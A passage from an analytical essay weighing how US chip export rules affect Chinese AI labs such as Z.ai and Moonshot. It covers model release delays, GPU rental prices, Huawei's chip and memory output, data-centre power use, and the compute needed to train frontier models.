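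The article is weak evidence about the rule's effects because it appeared only seven days after the rule took effect. That is too short a time to delay a model already due that month, unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance. The source linked the only delay that had already happened to distillation. The rule's effects on GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model were still forecasts, and Moonshot's forecast applies only if access is lost completely, while the rule allows for licences.

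GLM-5.5 might have been late anyway. Z.ai designed it with about three trillion parameters, four times the 750 billion in the model underlying its latest release. A first attempt at a new scale often runs into problems. The article's sources are unnamed, and people at a Chinese lab may have an interest in blaming American restrictions for a delay. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

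Rental prices offer a hint that doesn't depend on insiders. The Business Times cites an index on which the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in the last week of November. It also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both would be expected if Chinese labs were losing access, although a 7 percent fall in a few weeks could have other causes.

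In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It was built on the existing model, and the company said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, a lab can keep improving its models for a while without a large training run, as Z.ai had already done with GLM-5.3.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every major Moonshot release comes out five months behind the frontier, about where K3 was. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows to 11 months before the next one and averages eight. If they are 12 months apart, it grows to 17 and averages 11. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both the maximum and average lag, and so would strong models from other Chinese labs, but a rule that affects all the labs at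 once would mean fewer strong models from those labs.

### Whether Chinese chips can replace the lost ones

Some commentators expect the gap to widen. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation as a combined attack on methods the labs had long relied on. Ahmed gives nine months as a possible gap, only one month more than CAISI's spring estimate for DeepSeek V4.

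The main argument for a wider gap is that Huawei can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia produces 23 million. Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese manufacturers were only beginning to make it in quantity, and US rules stop Huawei from buying it abroad. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with more memory, Huawei would be limited by China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, which lacks the most advanced production machines and fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC. Epoch therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

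To compensate for its weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them into one system, which takes more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or around 2.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI's disclosed figures work out at about 1.1 kilowatts each. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries, since it has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, as Ostrovsky notes. But the Horinger centre has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

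Those who expect the labs to cope point out that the labs need far fewer chips than Nvidia sells. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days, and that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of that class could support the whole project, including experiments, if they were available for much of a year. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. That would be enough for three to six such projects if nobody used the chips for anything else, but mass production was due to start only in the second half of the year.

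Graylin, writing in July, thought the export controls were hurting Chinese labs but had also pushed them into lasting adaptations, so that further tightening would achieve less. Moonshot expected a year or more between models, which suggests that at least one lab thought tighter controls could still do it serious harm. Chinese buyers might also get more Nvidia chips legally. Ostrovsky cites a think-tank estimate that the American rules for H200 sales could have let in up to 890,000 of those chips. That would roughly equal Huawei's entire output for 2026, but China's own import limits stood in the way.

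Cunningham's estimate is for a model that needs as much compute as K3, released in July 2026. If the compute needed for a frontier model keeps growing fourfold a year, the same 50,000 Huawei chips will take more than six months to pre-train the 2027 equivalent of K3. Domestic chips can therefore fairly soon let a Chinese lab repeat what it has already done, but to avoid falling further behind the American labs, it needs a chip supply that grows as fast as theirs.
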